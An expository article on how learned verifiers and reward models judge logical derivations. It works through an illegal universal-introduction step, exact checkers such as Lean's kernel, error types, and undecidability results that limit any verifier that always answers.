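# Approximate verification of logical derivations by learned verifiers and reward models

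## Derivations, entailment and learned verifiers

A derivation is a sequence of statements, each of which is a premise or purports to follow from earlier ones. Mathematical proofs are derivations, and so are the intermediate steps that a language model writes before it gives an answer. About a century ago, logicians worked out what makes a derivation correct in a fixed formal language, and computer programs can now check this. But people and language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which those programs cannot process, so learned verifiers are used instead. A learned verifier is a neural network trained or prompted to judge whether a derivation, a single step or a hypothesis is correct, but no theorem guarantees that its verdict is right.

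Developers use a learned verifier's verdicts to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through unfinished ones, and to train other models. A learned verifier is called a reward model when its score is used to select outputs or train another model. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) also credit learned verifiers with helping to achieve gold-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. How useful a verdict is depends on what was checked, and several different checks are called verification. A six-line derivation is enough to show how they differ.

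### A derivation with one illegal step

First-order logic is the standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their relations. Its formulas contain relation symbols such as L, connectives such as → ("if … then"), and the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃y ("there is a y"). The derivation below can be read with whole numbers as the objects and L(x, y) meaning "y is larger than x". Line 1 is then true because every number has a larger one, and line 6 is false because no single number is larger than all numbers.

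| Line | Statement | Justification | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x ∃y L(x, y) | premise | accept |
| 2 | ∃y L(a, y) | universal elimination on line 1, with a for x | accept |
| 3 | L(a, b) | assumption: let b be such a y | accept |
| 4 | ∀x L(x, b) | universal introduction on line 3 | reject: a occurs in the assumption at line 3 |
| 5 | ∃y ∀x L(x, y) | existential introduction on line 4 | not reached |
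| 6 | ∃y ∀x L(x, y) | existential elimination on lines 2 and 3–5, which closes the assumption | not reached |

The pattern comes from Harvey Mudd College's *Notes on Misproofs* (2012), a course handout on common mistakes in formal proofs. The error concerns universal introduction, the rule that leads from a statement about one named object to a statement about all objects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains, the rule corresponds to what mathematicians do when they write "let n be a natural number", show that n has some property, and conclude that every natural number has it. This is legitimate only if n is arbitrary, so the formal rule requires that the name not occur in any premise or assumption on which the statement rests. In line 3 the name a is no longer arbitrary, because b stands for a number larger than a in particular.

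An exact checker is a program that accepts a formal derivation if and only if every step obeys the rules. It can find this fault without using any facts about numbers. For each line, it keeps a list of the assumptions on which the line rests. To check line 2, it removes ∀x from line 1, replaces x with a, and compares the result with line 2 symbol by symbol. Line 3 is an assumption, so line 3's list contains line 3 itself. The checker runs two tests on line 4. First, replacing x with a in L(x, b) must give line 3, and it does. Second, a must not occur in any assumption on line 3's list, but it occurs in L(a, b), so the checker rejects the derivation. All of these tests compare finite strings, so the checker always halts with the right answer.

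The formula on line 4 would be correct in a different derivation. From ∀x ∀y L(x, y), two eliminations give L(a, b), and ∀x L(x, b) then follows by the rule, because the only premise does not mention a. Whether a step is correct therefore depends on everything that precedes it, and a verifier that receives only the step cannot judge it.

The handout's version has P(x) → Q(y) where the table has L(x, y). Line 4 breaks the same rule, but the conclusion follows from the premise. If no object has property P, the conditional is trivially true for every x, whichever object is chosen as y. If some object has P, the premise implies that some object has Q, and choosing that object as y makes the conditional true for every x. An exact checker correctly rejects both derivations at line 4, even though the conclusion follows from the premise in the handout's version but not in the table's.

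### Four tasks under one name

"Verification" can mean checking a fully formal derivation, deciding whether a conclusion follows when nobody has supplied a derivation, checking an informal derivation with gaps, or judging a hypothesis against data.

Checking a fully formal derivation is decidable, meaning that some procedure always halts with the correct yes or no. The textbook chapter *Natural Deduction for First Order Logic* notes that for anything longer than a classroom exercise, languages such as that of the proof assistant Lean scale better than the natural deduction in the table. Lean's exact checker is its kernel, a comparatively small program that tests every step against the system's axioms and rules. Exact checking can also be fast. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public benchmark of Lean checkers, the quickest checker listed verified all of Mathlib, the Lean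 community's mathematical library, in 63 seconds. The exported library takes up 5.9 gigabytes and has 112.1 million lines.

A decidable check can still be slow on some inputs. A single step in Lean can require a calculation that isn't written out, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/identical-nesting"* exploits this with a file of only 172 lines. The file contains two copies of a deeply nested expression, and the checker must confirm that they are equal. A checker that compares the copies before expanding any definitions finishes in time proportional to the depth of the nesting. One that expands one side at a time can end up checking a number of combinations that grows exponentially.

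A conclusion follows from premises, or is entailed by them, if it is true in every situation where the premises are true. A situation is a collection of objects and the relations that hold among them. Three objects are enough to show that line 1 of the running example does not entail line 6. If L holds only from the first object to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third to the first, then line 1 is true because every object has a partner, but line 6 is false because no object is the partner of all three.

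The difficulty of the question in general depends on the logic used to state it. In the table, the premises are a finite list.

| Logic | What the quantifiers range over | Does the conclusion follow? | Best available procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | no quantifiers, only whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not", "if" | decidable | try all 2ⁿ ways of making n basic statements true or false |
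| First-order | objects | semi-decidable | generate derivations one after another and check each |
| Second-order, full semantics | objects, and all properties and relations of objects | not even semi-decidable | none that confirms every yes |

Entailment in first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that some procedure confirms every entailment that holds but may run forever on one that does not. One such procedure generates every finite sequence of formulas and uses an exact checker to test whether each is a derivation of the conclusion from the premises. If the conclusion follows, the procedure eventually finds a derivation, because Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 established that the standard rules can derive whatever first-order premises entail. Otherwise it runs forever, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide first-order entailment in every case.

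Looking for counterexamples at the same time helps with some of the negative answers, such as the ring of three objects, but not all of them. For example, suppose the premises are that every object has a larger one and that "larger than" is transitive (if c is larger than b, and b is larger than a, then c is larger than a). It does not follow that something is larger than itself, because the whole numbers satisfy both premises and no whole number is larger than itself. But in any finite collection that satisfies the first premise, a chain of ever larger objects must eventually return to one it has already passed, and transitivity then makes that object larger than itself. A search through finite situations would therefore never find a counterexample.

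Second-order logic adds quantifiers over properties, and under full semantics "all properties" means every subset of the domain, definable or not. These quantifiers allow the induction axiom to be stated in a single sentence: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. Together with two simple axioms about the successor, this sentence determines the natural numbers up to a relabelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that any procedure that confirmed all second-order validities would also confirm every truth of elementary arithmetic, which results of Gödel and Tarski rule out. Hintikka and Montague later showed that the set of these validities cannot even be defined in the language of second-order arithmetic. Henkin's more permissive semantics restores completeness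 by letting "all properties" range over a restricted stock of properties, but the axioms then no longer determine the natural numbers up to a relabelling.

The same entry also lists decidable cases, including first-order logic with only one-place predicates, the arithmetic of addition alone, and the arithmetic of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. The handout's derivation with P and Q belongs to the first of these, but the version with the two-place relation L does not. A written derivation can be checked whether or not the logic is decidable. Even for second-order logic, one can fix a set of rules and compare strings exactly as before, although the rules will not derive every conclusion that follows.

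Judging a hypothesis against data is a different task from checking a derivation. Suppose the data are the three objects in the ring and the hypothesis is "every object bears L to some object". A program can test any first-order statement on a finite table of facts by running through the objects, and this hypothesis passes. So does "every object bears L to exactly one object". A fourth object that bore L to two others would satisfy the first hypothesis but not the second, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. Exact evaluation can therefore settle whether a hypothesis fits the data, but there is no derivation to check for its truth beyond the data.

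### The gap between two steps

Informal derivations fall between formal derivations and the bare question of entailment. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either a logical axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". He adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article that strictly follows this definition. Published proofs state the main steps and leave the rest to the reader. A derivation is semi-formal when its structure is explicit but some justifications are missing.

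The more justification a derivation omits, the more work it takes to check. If a single line is missing, a program can try each rule on the lines already present and see whether one application bridges the gap. The candidates multiply as more lines go missing. If 20 rule applications are possible at each point, a gap of five lines leaves 3.2 million sequences to try, and a gap of ten lines about ten trillion. In the extreme case, the author writes only the premise, "therefore" and the conclusion, and checking that one step means deciding entailment without any intermediate lines. Larger gaps thus move the task from checking towards proving, and the limits in the table above start to matter only at the proving end.

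The de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is a rough measure of the gaps in the human proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and gives this as the reason why so few of the field's theorems had formal proofs. A large factor also makes the informal proof harder for a learned verifier to judge, because the verifier has to supply most of the argument.

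Lean's users also leave gaps, and close them with automation that searches for the missing steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on a verification project in Lean, points out that nobody needs to trust this automation, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof. The search may fail or run too long, but it cannot get a false step accepted. A learned verifier that reads informal text has no kernel to check the steps it fills in, so a mistake in those steps carries into its verdict.

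A grader may also mark a step as wrong because the author left out too much, even though the step follows. Whether an informal proof counts as correct therefore depends partly on a convention about how much an author may omit. This convention varies with the readers and the field, and exact checkers have nothing comparable.

### What learned verifiers take in and put out

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat a verifier as a function that takes a problem statement and the opening steps of a solution, and returns YES if the last of those steps is a legitimate inference from everything before it and NO otherwise. To check a whole solution, one runs the function on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The first NO marks the first faulty step. After that step the function may return anything, since it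 is no longer clear what a correct continuation would be. On the running example, a perfect verifier returns YES three times and then NO, and its outputs for lines 5 and 6 do not matter. A string of valid but pointless steps passes, so someone must still compare the last line with the goal.

Learned verifiers differ in what they score. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the main designs. An outcome reward model reads the problem and a complete solution and gives the solution one score. Developers usually train it on whether the final answer is right, so labels are easy to obtain. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the steps before it. The user then combines the scores, for example by taking the lowest. Training this model requires labels for individual steps, which come from human annotators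 or automatic substitutes.

Both designs can output only a number, and the survey calls such verifiers discriminative. A generative verifier, which may judge final answers or single steps, writes an analysis before its verdict. Its score can come from the probability that the model assigns to the words of the verdict. The simplest way to get a generative verifier is to prompt an ordinary language model to judge, though V and colleagues report that models trained for the purpose often do better on reasoning benchmarks.

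Given the running example, a good outcome reward model returns one low score. A good process reward model returns six scores, with a sharp drop at the fourth. A good generative verifier writes that *a* occurs in the open assumption, and then "incorrect". The two reward models should disagree on the handout's version with *P* and *Q*. Its conclusion follows, so a model trained on final answers should score it highly, but a process reward model should still mark line 4 as wrong. Both models would be right by their own standards, since the first scores the conclusion and the second scores each step.

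### Two kinds of error and two kinds of soundness

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts something incorrect and a false rejection when it rejects something correct. Learning theorists call these soundness mistakes and completeness mistakes. The two are rarely equally harmful. Balcan and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a system that accepts a wrong step then builds on it, whereas after a wrongful rejection it can often have the generator try again. Builders of exact checkers also treat false acceptances as the worse error. Lean Kernel Arena sorts its entrants first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. It also lets a checker decline a test, an option that many learned verifiers lack.

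Small error rates can still make a verifier unreliable. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones, and it checks 1,000 solutions to a hard problem, of which 100 are correct. It accepts 90 correct solutions and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted solutions are wrong. When a verifier checks each step, the chance of a false rejection also grows with the length of the derivation. If a process reward model wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct 20-step derivation has only a 67% chance of passing with no step flagged (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

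The word "sound" applies to both verifiers and proof systems, with different meanings. A sound verifier never accepts a derivation that breaks the rules, while a sound proof system has rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Either can exist without the other. The rules in Irving Copi's *Symbolic Logic* (1954) were faulty, and Copi corrected them in the third printing, in 1958. In between, Copi published a variant with a different restriction on universal generalisation, which is the rule at line 4 under another name. Parry (1965), in *Comments on a variant form of natural deduction*, showed that the variant was also incorrect and that adding the 1958 correction did not fix it. Prawitz (1967), in *A note on existential instantiation*, repeats the finding and calls the system unsound. A verifier that enforced the variant's rules exactly would be sound, but it would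 still accept some invalid arguments.

Researchers have studied both kinds of soundness for Lean. For the program, *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. For the logic, Carneiro had proved Lean's rules consistent relative to standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets, but that proof does not apply directly to Lean 4 because of its new features. The published version, *Lean4Lean* (2026), presents a second checker for Lean 4 that is independent of the official one, 20% to 50% slower, and able to verify all of Mathlib. The checker is written in Lean itself so that people can prove theorems about it, and part of that work remains to be done.

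The standard for a learned verifier is usually a set of judgements rather than fixed rules. Balcan and colleagues assume an ideal verifier that always agrees with an oracle, such as a human expert, and count disagreements with it as mistakes. If the expert overlooks the proviso at line 4 and accepts the line, a learned verifier that always agrees with the expert will accept it too.

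## What undecidability rules out

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on expert opinion. In first-order logic, this makes it possible to prove that a learned verifier must be wrong about some entailments if it accepts inputs of any length and always answers. The proof establishes much less about networks with bounded input, and several changes to the task avoid its conclusion but have drawbacks.

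### From programs to sentences

A conclusion C follows from premises P exactly when the sentence "if P then C" is valid, meaning true in every situation. A search through all derivations confirms every valid first-order sentence but runs forever on the others.

In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) proved that no effective method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. An argument from his earlier work showed that no such method exists for a certain system of arithmetic. That system adds only finitely many axioms to first-order logic, so Church joined them into a single formula U. A statement R is then provable in the system if and only if U → R is provable in logic alone, so a method for deciding provability in logic would also decide it for the system. Church's proof concerns provability, but he notes in a footnote that Gödel's completeness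 theorem makes this equivalent to validity.

*On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) reached the same result using machines. For each machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints the symbol 0. Modern versions usually replace printing 0 with halting. The premises describe a program's starting state and how each state leads to the next, and the conclusion is that the program halts. If the program halts, one can derive the conclusion by following the run step by step. If it never halts, the endless run is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

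Now suppose that V is a verifier that takes any first-order sentence and always outputs "valid" or "not valid". A programmer can use V to write a program D that works as follows:

1. D reconstructs its own text, which a standard programming trick allows, and builds the sentence stating that D halts if run as written.
2. D runs V on this sentence.
3. If V outputs "valid", D enters an endless loop. If V outputs "not valid", D halts.

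Both outputs are wrong. If V outputs "valid", D never halts, so the sentence is not valid. If V outputs "not valid", D halts, so the sentence is valid. V must also make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections to V, and the combined program would be right about every sentence, which the same construction shows is impossible.

The argument assumes only that V is a program and that it always halts with an answer. A neural network meets both conditions. Nesterov describes a trained network as a program that applies a long series of matrix multiplications and similar operations to its input and returns a number. A generative verifier might write an analysis without reaching a verdict, but developers cap the length of its output, and a run that hits the cap can count as a rejection.

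*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models in general. Given any list of models that a program can enumerate, each model fails on some question, whatever its architecture, training procedure or prompt. The proof presupposes a correct answer function that lies outside the list, and a sceptic could object that this function is contrived to make the models fail. That objection doesn't apply to first-order entailment, which logicians defined long before language models existed.

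Undecidability concerns the infinite collection of questions about whether programs terminate, so it rules out an algorithm that answers all of them correctly. It does not rule out a correct answer for a single program, because one of the two answers is right and a one-line program that prints it exists. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) points out that language models sometimes give a confident verdict on whether a piece of code terminates, and attributes the verdict to statistical inference rather than any decision procedure. That is a fair warning about the general method, but the individual verdict may still be correct.

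The result also doesn't determine which kind of error V makes. V makes only false rejections if it searches for a derivation for an hour and outputs "not valid" when it finds none, and only false acceptances if it accepts everything.

### Training on computed data

A trained network is still a finite list of numbers that a program applies to an input, so the argument covers any single network, whatever its training data. Training a new network whenever longer sentences come up doesn't avoid the argument either. Suppose a program takes a sentence, generates training problems of the same length, labels them with a theorem prover, trains a network on them, and returns that network's verdict on the sentence. This is still one program that always answers, so D can run it in place of V. The theorem prover can confirm valid sentences, but the program has to stop it at some point on the others and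 then either guess their labels or leave them out.

Training usually also involves random numbers, for example in the initial weights. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro showed in the 1950s that randomness does not help when only one answer is right. As Bienvenu and Porter state the result in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014), if a probabilistic computation generates a particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then a deterministic computation can generate it too. For entailment, the sequence comes from listing all first-order sentences in a fixed order and writing 1 for each valid sentence and 0 for each of the others. No deterministic program generates this sequence, so a randomised training scheme has probability zero of producing a full set of correct verdicts.

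Randomness can help when many answers are acceptable, but it does not let a verifier judge every statement of arithmetic. Tossing a coin forever generates a non-computable sequence with probability one, which by definition no program can do. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, neither proves nor refutes some statements. Suppose a verifier may label these as it likes, provided that all its verdicts are consistent with one another and with the axioms. Infinitely many sets of verdicts are then correct, but Bienvenu and Porter explain that every probabilistic algorithm has probability zero of producing one of them, and that the chance of getting just the first n verdicts right falls to zero as n grows.

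### A table for every length

The best objection to the argument is that real networks accept inputs only up to some maximum length. Only finitely many sentences fit within that length, and each is either valid or not, so there is a finite table of the right answers and a program that contains it. Undecidability alone therefore cannot show that a network with a bounded input makes any errors.

The program D has the same difficulty. D contains V, so the sentence about D is longer than the text of V. If V is a network with a trillion one-byte weights, that text takes up a terabyte. An input window of a million tokens holds only a few megabytes, so the sentence V would fail on is too long for V to receive.

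The objection establishes that a correct table exists for each length, but no algorithm produces that table when given the length. If one did, we could decide any sentence by measuring its length, producing the table, and looking up the answer.

This sometimes affects a single bounded network. Suppose a short program generates all of a network's training data and then trains the network. D can contain that program instead of the weights, and the sentence about D may then be short enough to fit into the network's window. If it fits, the network is wrong about it. This construction doesn't work for a network trained on terabytes of human text, because D would have to include the text.

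The missing information is compact. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of up to 20 symbols, far too many to store a table of which ones are valid sentences. But a program can reconstruct the table from just the number of valid sentences. It generates derivations one after another and crosses off each valid sentence when its derivation appears. Once the count reaches the given number, none of the remaining strings is a valid sentence. The number takes up at most 113 bits, although the search may run for an extremely long time. It must be exact, because the program would reject a valid sentence if the number were one too low and never stop if the number were one too high.

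*Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2016) proves that, in a suitably economical programming language, the number of halting programs of up to n bits cannot be described in much fewer than n bits. Suppose that a program of n − d bits could compute this number. One could then find all the halting programs, run them, and pick a string that none of them prints. That string has no description of n bits or fewer, but this procedure describes it in about n − d bits plus a small overhead, so d cannot exceed some fixed constant. A translation turns each program into a sentence that is longer by at most a roughly constant factor, so the number of valid sentences of length n also contains an amount of incompressible information that grows in proportion to n.

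A network with billions of weights can easily store a few thousand such bits, but they have to come from somewhere. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin investigates whether chance or people could supply them. He considers a universal program that outputs 0 or 1 on some inputs and runs forever on others. A table for all n-bit inputs must match the program's output where there is one, but may contain anything elsewhere. Levin proves that any such table holds about n bits of information about which programs halt. A randomised algorithm produces such a table with probability at most roughly 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100, ignoring slowly varying factors in the bound.

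People are a less clear-cut case. Gödel believed that mathematicians might keep finding new axioms that become evident from the meaning of the basic concepts, and that no machine could imitate this. If so, training data written by mathematicians might contain information that no algorithm can generate. Levin replies with the Independence Postulate. Roughly, if a sequence can be located in the physical world with short directions, it contains very little information about any sequence that has a short mathematical definition. Since a library of training data is a physical sequence and the list of valid sentences is a mathematical one, the postulate would rule out a training process that keeps supplying the missing bits as n grows. Levin supports it with theorems that computation and chance, alone or combined, cannot increase the information one sequence holds about another. He compares the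 postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. He concedes that it is unprovable, and someone who shares Gödel's view can consistently reject it.

### Asking for less than a verdict on everything

The most common way to avoid undecidability is to require a formal derivation, because checking one is decidable. The user then gets no verdict on conclusions that follow from the premises but come without a derivation.

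The missing derivation may also be far too long to write. No computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest derivation. Suppose f were such a function, so that every valid sentence of n symbols had a derivation of at most f(n) symbols. A program could take any sentence, compute f(n), and run an exact checker on every string of up to f(n) symbols. The sentence would be valid exactly when one of them passed, so the program would decide first-order validity, which is impossible.

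It follows that neither f(n) = 2ⁿ nor a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below, works as a bound. For each function, infinitely many theorems have no derivation that short. Better rules would not change this, because the argument assumes only that an exact checker exists and that every valid sentence has some derivation. The missing information about the table can also be supplied by identifying the valid sentence whose shortest derivation is longest. A program given that sentence can find the length of its shortest derivation, search all derivations up to that length, and then stop. Levin credits Barzdin with the similar observation that listing all halting programs up to a given length requires knowing only the slowest one.

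Negative verdicts are harder to support. A verifier can back some of them with a counterexample, such as the ring of three objects for the running example, but no scheme of checkable evidence can support every correct "not valid". If every sentence that is not valid had finite evidence that a program could check, a program could decide validity by searching for a derivation and for such evidence in parallel, which contradicts undecidability. Allowing infinite counterexamples that a program can compute still leaves some correct negative verdicts without support. According to *On the arithmetical complexity of models*, Kreisel and Mostowski independently showed in 1953 that some first-order sentences are true in certain situations, but in none whose objects are the natural numbers and whose relations a program can compute.

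Another option is to fix a bound k in advance and ask whether a derivation of at most k symbols exists. This question is decidable for every k, although answering it can take enormous computing time. A "no" means only that there is no derivation within the bound. No computable rule for choosing k covers every theorem, so some valid sentences will always be labeled negative.

A user can also keep to a decidable fragment of logic, such as the one with only one-place predicates, but this limits what they can express. It can be hard to tell which fragments are decidable. Church's note shows that provability is undecidable even for formulas that begin with three existential quantifiers followed by any number of universal ones and contain no other quantifiers. Within a decidable fragment, the proof that errors are unavoidable no longer applies, but a learned verifier may still make them.

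A verifier that may decline to answer need never be wrong. For example, it can search for derivations and finite counterexamples for an hour and output "don't know" if it finds neither. *Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs* (Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch, 2018) distinguishes procedures that announce when they will not answer, procedures that run forever instead, and procedures that always answer but are sometimes wrong. Without the announcement, a user cannot tell a refusal from a slow answer.

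A verifier that always halts and is never wrong must decline on infinitely many sentences, since a programmer could otherwise fill in the finitely many missing answers. The program D provides one such sentence if it is written to loop when the verifier outputs either "valid" or "don't know". Both definite verdicts would then be false, so a verifier that is never wrong must output "don't know". D therefore loops, and the correct verdict is "not valid". Anyone who knows that the verifier is never wrong can work this out and add the answer, but the improved verifier must decline on another sentence. This argument does not determine what share of sentences a verifier must decline. Letting a learned verifier decline also does not make it error-free, because it learns when to decline and may answer when it should not.

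### Verdicts that may change

The remaining approaches let a verifier answer for every sentence and revise its answers later. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studies procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. For first-order validity, one change is enough. The procedure first outputs "not valid", then searches for a derivation and switches to "valid" if it finds one. Its last answer is correct for every sentence. But a user who sees "not valid" after a year of searching has no general way to tell whether that answer is final. No program can compute how long to wait, because it could then decide validity by waiting that long and reading off the answer. A developer who uses the answers to select a solution or train a model needs them by some deadline, and at any computable deadline some of them will be wrong.

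*Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) describes the same idea as an endless series of guesses. The procedure solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and identical. Putnam proves that a property is decidable by trial and error exactly when both the property and its negation have the form "there is an a such that, for every b, R holds", where R is a decidable relation. All such properties are definable in the language of arithmetic. Tarski showed that arithmetical truth is not definable in that language, so no trial-and-error procedure eventually settles on the right answer for every arithmetical statement.

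Many learned verifiers output a score rather than a verdict, but ordinary probability theory cannot supply probabilities to serve as these scores. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it must be at least as probable as the axioms, even for someone who has not calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet.

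Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the probability assigned to the sentence on that day. A deductive process outputs more theorems over time. A trader is a trading strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n is at most a fixed power of n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks a limited sum until the deductive process outputs the theorem, and after that it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

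Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that no trader can exploit. Each day, one routine combines a growing number of traders into a mixture, giving each a budget that limits its losses. A second routine then tries lists of prices until it finds one at which the mixture can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The mixture's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. If any trader could exploit the prices, the mixture could too, so none can.

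It follows that the price of every sentence settles towards a limit, which is 1 if the sentence is provable, 0 if it is refutable, and strictly between them if it is neither. A price can also be close to 1 before the sentence has been proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, running the program on input n proves the statement that its output is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take an enormous amount of time. These statements are easy to write down, so a trader could profit from the pattern if their prices stayed low. The price of the nth statement on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run.

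Nobody can know in general when to rely on this method. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. For a margin of one cent, the price would have to stay above 99 cents. If such a function existed, one could decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was lower than the function allows for a provable sentence. One of the searches would always succeed, because an unprovable sentence's price settles below $1.

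Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Outputting numbers between 0 and 1 is not enough to give a network those guarantees. The network would have to keep revising its scores as new theorems arrived, in a way that no efficient trader could exploit. If a developer adds a cut-off to the prices, for instance by accepting a sentence of length n if its price on day n² is above 95 cents, the result is again a program that always answers, and D can run it in place of V.

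## Being right on most statements

A verifier that gives an answer for every first-order sentence must be wrong about infinitely many of them, but an infinite set can still be sparse. Only 20 of the infinitely many powers of two are below a million, for example. If a verifier's errors were that rare, few users would notice them. The computer scientist Albert Meyer raised this possibility in the early 1970s. Astor and colleagues quote his hope that "a reasonable fraction of the 'interesting' sentences are effectively decidable". Meyer then dropped the word "interesting" and asked what fraction of all first-order sentences a program can correctly classify as valid or not valid.

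To make the question precise, Meyer considered programs that may abstain but are never wrong. A set of whole numbers is approximable to within ε if such a program can test the first n numbers for membership and, in the long run, abstain on at most a fraction ε of them. The definition applies to sentences once they are numbered.

Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that whether a program can solve the halting problem correctly on most inputs depends on how programs are numbered. *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, reports her finding that one can pad a programming language with so many trivial programs that always giving the same answer is wrong on only an exponentially small share of inputs. For languages without such padding, by her argument, any program that is never wrong must abstain on at least a fixed share of inputs.

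### Four kinds of approximate procedure

Astor (2014) points out in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* that there is no uniform probability distribution on an infinite list, so researchers define "almost all" using asymptotic density. They compute a set's share of all inputs of up to n symbols and let n grow. The set contains almost all inputs if this share tends to 1 and is negligible if it tends to 0. Astor and colleagues distinguish four kinds of procedure that are correct on almost all inputs but differ in what they may do on the rest.

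| Kind | Behaviour on the negligible remainder | System with the same kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | runs forever | a prover that searches without a time limit |
| Coarse | may answer wrongly | a learned verifier that must give a verdict |
| Dense | may run forever or answer wrongly | a generative verifier with no cap on its analysis |
| Effectively dense | announces that it abstains | a verifier that is never wrong but may output "don't know" |

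The last column matches procedures only by their kind of fault. A prover is a generic procedure only if it eventually answers almost all inputs, and nobody has shown that any learned verifier is right on almost all sentences. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) sorts imperfect halting testers by the same three faults.

An effectively dense procedure becomes coarse if every "don't know" is replaced with "no", and generic if it loops instead. But a problem can have a coarse procedure and no generic one. Let A be an undecidable set of whole numbers whose members a program can list, such as the numbers of the halting programs. Given a string of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether the number of zeros before the first 1 is in A. Strings that begin with exactly n zeros make up a share of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of all long strings. This share is not negligible,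 so a generic procedure must answer for at least one of them. Running the procedure on all these strings in parallel until one gives an answer would then decide whether n is in A, which is impossible because A is undecidable. This argument is from Jockusch and Schupp (2010), *Generic computability, Turing degrees, and asymptotic density*.

A procedure that is allowed to make errors avoids this argument. It counts the zeros, lists members of A for as many steps as the string has symbols, and outputs "yes" if the count has appeared and "no" otherwise. For each count n, it stops making errors once the strings are long enough, so the overall share of errors tends to zero. All its errors are false rejections, but a user who sees a "no" can't tell whether the string was long enough. Jockusch and Schupp also constructed problems with a generic procedure and no coarse one, so neither kind of procedure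 is stronger than the other.

Being right on almost all inputs is a strict requirement. In the example with the zeros, a program that stores the correct answers for n = 0 to 19 and abstains otherwise is never wrong and answers for all but about one string in a million. Storing more answers brings the share of strings covered as close to 1 as a developer likes, but no single program reaches 1 in the limit.

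A procedure can also announce its abstentions and still answer almost as many inputs. Astor and colleagues prove that if a procedure is never wrong and answers a share d of inputs in the long run, then for any ε > 0 another procedure answers at least a share d − ε and announces that it abstains on the rest. For example, suppose that a prover eventually answers at least 90% of the sentences of each length. A program can run the prover on all sentences of a given length in parallel until the prover has answered 89% of them, and then abstain on the others. The programmer must know the 90% figure in advance, because with too high an estimate the program might run forever.

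### Easy for trivial reasons

Some undecidable problems are easy on almost all inputs. *Asymptotic density and the theory of computability* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2016) gives the Post correspondence problem as an example. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether one can choose a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, so that joining the first words gives the same text as joining the second words. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no program decides this for every input.

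In any solution, one word of the opening pair must be the beginning of the other, because the two must match from the first letter. A program can therefore output "no" if the list has no such pair and give no answer otherwise. This program is never wrong, but it never outputs "yes". For random lists of up to s pairs with words of up to s letters, the chance that it gives no answer is at most 2s(s + 1)/2ˢ, which is about 0.08% for s = 20.

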